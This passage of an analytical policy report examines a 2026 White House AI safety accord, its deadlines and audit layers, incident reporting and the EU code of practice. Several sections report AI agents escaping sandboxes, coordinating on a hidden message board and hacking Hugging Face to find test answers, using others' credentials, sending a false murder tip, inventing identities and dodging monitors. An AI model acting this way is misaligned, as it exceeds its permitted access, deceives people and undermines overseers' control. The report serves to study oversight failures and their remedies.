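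The quoted text also does not define independence, although the third and fourth layers depend on it. An audit firm that earns most of its income from one AI company has a strong reason to keep that company happy, and a director with a large shareholding may lose money if a release is delayed. The companies could adopt an outside definition. California, for example, has just created a process for validating AI auditors.

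The accord also has no exit clause. A company can presumably leave by saying so, or stop complying without telling anyone. A notice period would at least warn customers and officials before a promise lapsed. The quoted text does not define "frontier model", so a company could decide that the accord does not apply to its cheaper models. Price is a poor guide to danger, since even OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra carries the company's highest cyber rating.

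Six competitors can agree on a page of principles much faster than on a detailed rulebook, and they can add detail as they learn. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument to reporters after the signing, calling the accord "a start". This defence is fair if the companies add the detail and then revise it.

### The task force and the first dates

On the day of the signing, Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. He did not name any members or explain how it would work. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the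 War Department's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The NSA, whose director sets the American cyber threshold, belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton heads. None of the four leaders is from CAISI, which runs the government's testing agreements.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period would end on 12 February 2027. By then the task force is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

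It also commissioned a separate assessment from the president's science advisers. They will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", which is the topic closest to the accord.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders divided the work. Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold their newest models from British testers. Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. Citing Bloomberg, Stan adds that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

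The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the companies. CNA quotes parts of the White House statement on that meeting. The companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Some important steps still have no deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

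| Due | Step | Layer | How firm the promise is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Internal team | Companies "agreed" | CNA |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside auditor | Companies "agreed" | CNA |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Internal controls | Companies "agreed" | CNA |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | Internal controls | Reported as a commitment | The News International |
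| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Internal controls | Companies "committed" | CNA |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Board committee | Companies "will aim" to | CNA |
| No date | Complete an audit | Outside auditor | – | Faisal |
| No date | Put the controls fully into practice | Internal controls | – | Faisal |

Faisal reports that the White House used "will aim" for the measures in general, but in the passages CNA quotes, the phrase applies only to the board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the story, as reporting "official deadlines" for four central goals. On CNA's wording, the companies made their weakest promise about the board committee, the layer with the most authority. This may reflect who was at the meeting, since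 a company's representatives cannot easily commit directors who are supposed to be independent of them.

The companies have not set a date for the steps that would reduce the danger, so a company could meet every deadline without having any new control in operation. By the end of January it would have formed a team, hired an auditor, announced a process, written some roadmaps and standards, and held one board meeting. This order is reasonable, since most of these steps have to come first.

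The first board review is also likely to rely on limited evidence. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month at most before the committee met, and the standards might not be ready until the day of the meeting. The directors would then depend mainly on the company's own staff for information.

Auditors hired before the standards are written can comment on the drafts. That could improve the standards, but an auditor who helped write a rule has a reason to find later that it works well. For the same reason, financial auditors generally may not audit their own work. The companies could avoid the problem by taking advice on the standards from one firm and hiring another as the auditor.

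### How the dates compare with the speed of progress

The deadline for minimum standards is 124 days after the signing of the accord. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would about double in that time. By the formula given earlier, it would grow about 2.6-fold with METR's doubling time of 89 days and 1.5-fold with a doubling time of seven months.

That is quick, since technical standards often take years. But in the first 65 days, before the companies had any deadlines, OpenAI alone released three more models that it rated Critical for cyber: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra.

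In the days before the December meeting, there was also speculation about whether an AI breakthrough had put older encryption at risk. According to CNA, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Standards written in September might well not have covered this risk.

The greater difficulty begins after 31 January, because the companies have not announced a date for reviewing the standards. If the measured ability doubled every four months, it would grow nearly sevenfold in the 11 months from then to the end of 2027, while the standards could stay the same. The task force's 120-day period ends 12 days after the standards are due, so its report can improve them only if the companies are willing to reopen them.

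Rechecking the standards before each major release would solve this fairly cheaply, since most rechecks would probably change little.

### Who could write the standards and revise them

The accord's phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own or that all six share one set. A new industry body or the government could also take over writing the standards.

A company that writes its own standards can revise them fastest, because its engineers know how its models and filters work and can change a rule within days of finding a weakness. But as with safety frameworks, the company can loosen a rule just as quickly. A company with low standards may also get a good report from an auditor who checks it against its own rules, and outsiders would struggle to compare six different sets of rules.

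The signatories could write the standards together, as their promise to meet regularly suggests. A shared standard protects careful companies, because a company that spends a month testing a model loses less if its competitors must do the same. When one company discovers a new attack, all six can update their controls. But if all six must agree, the least willing company can hold back the rest.

Microsoft did not sign the accord, so it has not promised to follow the standards. It could still influence them, because it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, through which the companies will communicate with the task force.

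Joint standards also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to test a filter probably carries little risk, but an agreement to delay new models could look like competitors restricting supply, even if their motive was safety. The companies may therefore find it hardest to agree on delays, the control that would matter most if a model proved too dangerous to release. After the White House meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers were "moving together as one", a remark that plaintiffs could cite as evidence of coordination.

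The third possibility is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes rules for an industry and enforces them on its members. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set one up for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the best-known American example. FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects their firms, and can fine or expel them from the business.

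A similar body for AI could have permanent staff who revise the standards as models change, without waiting for the companies' next meeting or for Congress. It could hire specialists at salaries the government cannot match. It could also give every member the same tests, so the results would be comparable.

But FINRA's power comes from a statute. Most firms that trade securities with the public must belong to it, so a firm it expels loses much of its business. The SEC also reviews changes to FINRA's rules. Without a statute, a company facing a penalty under Clayton's version could resign and keep selling its models. The largest developers would probably fund the organisation and supply much of its expertise, and they might write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller competitors. Requiring government approval to loosen a rule would help prevent this, but it would not stop a company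 from leaving.

The government could also write the standards into law, which would extend them to companies that never signed the accord. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill shares many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. A statute could also define what makes an evaluation independent and protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety.

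But legislation tends to be slow, and Trump opposes new federal rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had already made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete. His point is a good reason to keep technical details out of legislation, as the EU does with its code of practice.

The signatories disagree about how much power a government or evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart, before the accord. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not block a model's deployment. Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's work and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. The accord avoids this disagreement by giving the auditor no power beyond reporting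 to the board committee.

To combine speed with protection, the companies could adopt a rule that lets any of them strengthen a control at once but requires the agreement of someone outside the company to loosen one. They could do this now, with the auditor deciding whether to agree, and a self-regulatory organisation or government agency could take over that role later.

### Periodic audits and embedded evaluators

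In September 2026, shortly before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These *embedded evaluators* can follow a model through training, internal use and release, whereas a periodic auditor examines the controls at set times and writes a report.

A company that releases a new model every two months could release five or six between annual audits. An embedded evaluator could examine each one in time to delay its release, and could change the tests after seeing how the model behaved. Embedded evaluators can also discover problems that formal tests don't reveal, such as staff turning off a monitor because it slows them down. An auditor might never learn of this if the monitor was on again by the next visit.

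Audits have some advantages over embedded teams. If auditors apply the same checks to every company, outsiders can compare the results, whereas each embedded team learns mostly about one company. A fixed scope also makes it harder for a company to steer auditors away from its weak points. And an auditor who leaves after a month has less time to become friendly with the staff, or to start worrying that a harsh report will end the access the work depends on.

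The first placements, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI, are temporary, so they are more like a long audit than permanent supervision. Evaluators working inside a company may also be unable to publish what they learn. Anthropic, for example, made redactions to METR's findings.

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company count an embedded team as its third layer. OpenAI already had agreements with Apollo and three other assessors when the companies set the deadline, so it may have little more to do. But Apollo's work concerns subversion by the models, so someone else would have to check OpenAI's controls on cyber attacks and biological weapons.

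The two approaches work best together. Embedded evaluators can identify a control that no longer suits the model, and auditors can later check whether the company replaced it. To do this, the auditors need to see the evaluators' full findings, including anything the company removed from the public version.

### Criticism and the answers to it

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The most common criticism is that a company faces no penalty for breaking its promise. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argued that the companies decide how fast to move, but the public is harmed when something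 goes wrong.

The accord relies on large technology companies to regulate themselves, but the Future of Life Institute had hoped for something different. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's Anthony Aguirre, who took the plan as a sign that officials knew such companies "cannot self-regulate".

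Trump defended self-policing, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He also praised the companies' record and expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who used AI for harm.

CAISI's evaluations show that outsiders can do useful work, though complexity is a good reason to choose evaluators carefully. Prosecution deals mainly with people who misuse a model, usually after the damage is done, and does little about a company whose controls have not kept up with its models.

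Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that advertised the accord's controls without having them. Private lawsuits could add some pressure. The signatories declared the controls and audits "critical" to a safe future, and someone harmed by a model could argue that a company without them had been careless by its own standard. Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such cases would take years, and a court might decide that a voluntary statement creates no legal duty.

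Critics can also point out that executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but none of them signed. Microsoft's missing signature matters more than AMD's or Palantir's, because Microsoft had joined the earlier commitments. The accord also does nothing about foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that release capable open-weight models. Its supporters can reply that it covers the leading American developers, whose models are the most capable, although that reply becomes weaker as other developers catch up.

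Some commentators are more hopeful about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Semafor judged that the December meeting added "heft" to the accord. The companies turned four general promises into steps with dates in a little over two months, without any threat of a penalty, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's claim that the accord was only a start.

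Zuckerberg also argued that the controls, audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* also lists public confidence among the accord's aims. But in the parts of the December statement that CNA quotes, the companies agreed to announce only their process for putting controls in place. They did not promise to name their auditors, publish their standards or report what the board committees conclude. Until they release that information, anyone outside the companies and the task force will have to trust that the companies met the other deadlines.

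## Incident reports as a reason to change controls

The standards that six companies are writing under the accord have no review date, so an incident may well be the first thing that forces them to change. OpenAI has already changed its controls more in response to incidents than on fixed dates. The company promised yearly reviews of its safety framework but did not revise the text for more than 18 months. However, it began rebuilding the security of its research systems within days of learning that its own models had attacked another company.

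### From an incident to a changed control

Suppose someone discovers that a chatbot's filter misses questions about poison gas when users ask them in Welsh. For the discovery to make anyone safer, an employee has to notice it, tell someone who can act on it, and work out why the filter failed. The company then has to change the filter, test the new version, and warn other developers whose filters may have the same gap.

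The process can break down at any point. Nobody will notice the gap if the company keeps records only of the requests it blocks. An employee who does notice may think it is just a curiosity, or report it to someone who cannot suspend the service. The analysis may stop too early, so that the company adds Welsh to the filter but leaves the same gap in Basque. The company may also decide not to share what it learned, because publishing it could help attackers, embarrass the company or give evidence to someone who wants to sue.

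### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It turned some safeguards off and ran the tests in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents that could not solve their tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

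The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on what becomes a shared message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in an internal service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees the message board and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the cyber test, and they advise letting it run |
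| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
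| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside reviewers publish theirs |

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the attack. A team saw the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. In June, staff traced an alert to the right test but misjudged how serious it was. In July, they fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the tests within two days, although the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the failure was as much about alignment as security, but the repair in early July had dealt only with security.

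OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to link the attack to its own agents. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete, and readers who saw only the first announcement of this one would have badly underestimated the problem. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as a "pre-release model". A week later, it said the model was a research prototype never intended for release. The company also said it was finding a small number of cases in which models had used other people's login details on other services. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

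OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to review the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis was 91 pages long, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. All the missed warnings came before that week. Public knowledge of them comes mostly from OpenAI, which at least deserves credit for publishing an unflattering account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used that account to report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

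### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July it blocked the test from running anywhere in the company and cut most of the research environment's connections. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it.

The lasting changes address the failures more directly. OpenAI put risky work behind two independent layers of network isolation, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. OpenAI is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Under such rules, the team that saw the message board in May would have known whom to tell. The compulsory monitoring and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm also date from this period.

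The investigation found that agents facing a task they could not do kept trying, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Tests of cyber skill would have missed this cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI is therefore training models to recognise a broken task and then ask for help or stop. Other developers can do the same even if their computer systems are very different from OpenAI's.

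OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident, and the monitor may still miss a new kind of attack.

### The September pause

A new incident soon tested the changes. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitor caught it. The isolation had failed again, but this time the company discovered the problem itself, without needing a victim's announcement to understand it.

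OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says these agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They found no easy way to do this while evading the monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

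OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The company now trains and tests its frontier models offline. This is a stronger control than another repair because the environment no longer needs a connection that agents might misuse. But ITHome notes that a model can reach more of the internet and the company's internal systems once OpenAI's staff start using it, and at that point OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

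By November, OpenAI had also built a system called Control Room that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it must get permission from Control Room, which denies permission for stopped tasks. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research stops until it is working again. A monitor can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. But the 35 seconds start only after the monitor or a person decides to intervene. In June, OpenAI's staff knew which test was causing trouble and decided to let it continue, so a faster switch would not have helped.

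Outsiders have confirmed only part of this progress. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

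OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra during the same 11 days, partly because of how the model behaved in internal tests. In this case, customers never encountered the problem because the model was not released. The cancellation did not stop OpenAI from developing more capable versions. Training resumed within days of the decision becoming public, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that pauses alone after an incident bears the whole burden, while its rivals can learn from the published findings without pausing. This gives companies a reason to keep pauses short and to want common rules.

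### How Anthropic responded

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its training environments. Like OpenAI, it stopped the risky work before looking for lasting controls. But a company that tests less also learns less about what its models can do.

Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. If so, the delay was closer to a planned precaution than to a fix for a known problem.

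TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and that the company took more than two months to inform the police. Another Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the department processed none of them and that its systems were not compromised.

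Neither incident seems to have done much damage, but minor cases like these are valuable. A model that fills in a real government form during a test has failed to distinguish the test from the real world, and next time it might order something or move money. Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems involved. Other developers can learn from such a report how a model misbehaved, but they cannot ask the affected organisation for its account.

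### Measuring the delay in Australia

The break-in at an Australian government health website shows that a warning can take months. An OpenAI agent gained access to a system connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September and admitted it publicly on 6 October.

The government therefore waited 84 days to learn of the access, and the public waited 110. Most of the government's wait came before OpenAI had discovered the access itself. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover it, depending on the exact date in August, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Even if OpenAI had told the Australian government immediately, the warning would have come more than six weeks after the event.

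A rule on prompt reporting would have shortened only the second part of the delay, from discovery to report, because deadlines in such rules usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. A rule that counts only from awareness can even give a company a reason not to look for incidents. To shorten the first part, before discovery, a company has to monitor its agents while they work or search its old records regularly.

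The danger also grows during the delay. If models' abilities double every four months, they increase by about 60% in 84 days. An operator that learns of a weakness after that long may face more capable agents than the one that first exploited it.

### Who receives the reports

In October 2026, days after Anthropic's disclosure about a false murder tip, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents faster. TRT Haber dates the instruction to 10 October. The group's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate corrections or a failure to take responsibility. According to UA.News, they called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step.

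The task force's warning may not be binding. A statement from a task force does not normally create a legal duty, and UA.News found no explanation of how officials would monitor compliance or what sanctions they might impose. However, companies have reason to take the warning seriously after the export control order against Anthropic.

Stan reports that the reporting system Emil Michael is building should give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Because it covers more than attacks by a company's own models, the system could reveal weaknesses before they lead to incidents. A jailbreak, for instance, may do no harm until someone uses it. To help other companies, however, the government would have to pass on what it learns, since developers cannot copy controls they have not heard about. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker,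 2026) reported in August that the measures the White House was developing with companies were secret.

Companies can warn each other more directly through the Frontier Model Forum. A rival that runs similar tests on similar models could act on a good warning the same day. Sharing a description of a flaw is also unlikely to raise the antitrust concerns that an agreement to delay models might. But the companies are competitors and choose what to share, and the public does not see the exchanges. Shared reports do seem to have some use. A developer whose answers appear in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* confirms that it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks.

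Government institutes receive information under their testing agreements and sometimes discover incidents themselves. TRT Haber describes a test in which UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had invented identities, contacted real people and tried to put malicious code into a widely used software project. The institute can also turn an incident into a test that it repeats on new models, as it did with supply-chain attacks.

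Developers also need to hear about flaws in their software. Within a day of the discovery, OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw its agents had used in early July. During the September pause, its agents found another flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI contacted them, so most users went without the fix for about eight months.

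### What protects a company that reports

A frank report can be used against the company that wrote it. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC and might use a report against a company in that role. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little as possible.

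Aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots and other staff can report their mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The task force could protect reports of near misses in the same way while leaving companies liable for serious harm and for hiding it. People whose systems a model has damaged should still be able to claim compensation, so the immunity should not be complete.

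Employees also need protection, since they are often the first to notice problems. OpenAI's new outside assessors will be able to talk to its researchers, which could bring out the kind of observation that was not passed on in May. But Mowshowitz points out that Apollo Research may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

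### Learning before the harm

The strongest argument for revising controls after incidents is that incidents provide better evidence than tests. A test can exaggerate a danger or miss it, and because it is artificial, a company can always dispute what it proves. After July 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that OpenAI's sandbox was good enough. Incidents also overcome the reluctance to spend money, as two training pauses in three months suggest. OpenAI now wants governments to turn its experience into requirements for the whole industry. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that lawmakers agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn.

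An incident report can prompt a change in controls only after someone has suffered the incident. Hugging Face and the Australian government, for example, had not agreed to help OpenAI improve its controls in this way. Learning from incidents is tolerable when the damage is small and reversible, but much less so when the first incident could be an epidemic.

Relying on incident reports also favours the dangers that are easiest to see. Nearly all the incidents of 2026 involved models that got into computer systems or sent messages to real institutions, which left records and gave someone reason to complain. A model that gives a little too much help with a biological weapon may leave no sign until long afterwards. A decline in monitorability is even harder to detect this way, because it makes incidents less likely to be noticed. A company that devotes its safety staff to preventing a repeat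 of the last break-in may have fewer people left to work on these problems.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records of its models' activity after July. A company that never searched would have a shorter list and might look safer. Regulators who compare companies by the number of reports would therefore penalize those that search most thoroughly. It makes more sense to compare how quickly each company found an incident, told those affected and corrected the cause.

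Companies can avoid some of the harm by treating near misses as seriously as break-ins. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 make investigations of misaligned behaviour part of the safety case for a training run, so a failed escape attempt can still lead to a change in controls. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in May, it would have had to explain the message board before it continued training.

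Companies can also use rehearsals to find weaknesses before an incident happens. UNIAN's *ШІ-компанії готуються до масштабної катастрофи* (2026), citing Axios, reports that leading AI companies are practising for a catastrophic incident, most often a cyber attack that disrupts banks, the internet, or power and water supplies. The specialists Axios interviewed expected one within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it was working through some scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. An exercise can show whether the person who receives an alert overnight has the authority to stop a training run and would use it, although it cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has imagined.

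## Laws and codes that require regular revision

Rehearsals and incident reports improve a company's controls only if the company acts on them. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that give companies less choice about whether to do so. Under these laws, or an accompanying code, developers of the most capable models must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and give reasons for changing them. The rules differ mainly in who decides whether a framework is good enough.

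### How the EU's law and its code fit together

The AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market some basic duties, such as documenting the model. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Their developers must test the models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

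The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The code of practice supplies such details. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show by other appropriate methods that they meet the Act's duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter's text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

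Besides Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the signatories include Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. The European Commission's (2025) list also contains much smaller firms, such as Accexible, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many frontier developers the safety chapter covers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

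### When a signatory must look again

A signatory has to keep two kinds of document current. Its framework describes how it manages severe risks in general, and a *model report* explains why the risks from a particular model are acceptable.

Measure 1.3 of the chapter requires a company to reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. Examples include a major change in how the company develops models, a safeguard that has become less effective, and a model that has gained new abilities or tendencies. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved another company's similar model. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have required OpenAI's competitors to reassess their frameworks too.

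In the reassessment, the company first considers whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It then lists any times it did not follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent a repeat. If it updates the framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

Measure 7.6 sets a shorter interval for model reports, requiring a company to update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being about as safe as an earlier, safe model. A company that releases a new model every two months will seldom reach the six-month limit, because it must do a full risk assessment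 before each release.

The company must also update a report when its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. To make this easier to recognise, it must write down in advance the foreseeable conditions that would undermine those reasons. Connecting the chatbot from earlier sections to the web would require an update, since the code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that requires one. The company would have to finish a full risk assessment before customers got the new version.

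Discoveries about the tests can also trigger an update, for instance if they show that earlier results were misleading. The code also asks companies to tell the AI Office when a model's chain of thought becomes harder to read, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. These clauses cover most of the ways a control can go out of date. Their weakness is that they depend on phrases such as "reasonable grounds" and "a reasonable amount of time", which the company interprets first.

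The deadlines for reporting incidents are more exact. Under Measure 9.3, a company must send a first report within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

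These deadlines, too, run only from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Counted from that day, OpenAI still took at least twice as long to warn the Australian government as the code allows for reporting a breach. But reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities in the EU, so a report made on time might not have reached Australia.

### How the code itself can change

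In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to set up a way of revising the chapter. They suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies can plan ahead. They also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases, and continuous guidance from the AI Office. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office must encourage and assist reviews of codes "as appropriate", but the article doesn't specify an interval.

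An ability that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in two years. A gap that long matters less for the chapter than it would for a list of tests, because it mainly sets out procedures. The chapter also requires each framework to be at least "state-of-the-art", so companies have to do more as safety methods improve, even if nobody rewrites the code. It is hard to decide what counts as state of the art at any given time, and a company and the AI Office may well disagree.

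The European Commission has so far clarified the existing text through guidance. Its study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It compares the code's requirements with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. Such guidance can appear much faster than a new code, but a company can reject a study's interpretation more easily than an amended text.

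The drafters also expected the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to become outdated. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving developers a quick way to show that a model does not belong in the category.

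EU legislators have changed the Act itself. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Commission's guidelines for the ban were not yet final when it took effect, and companies can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027.

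### How the Commission has used its powers

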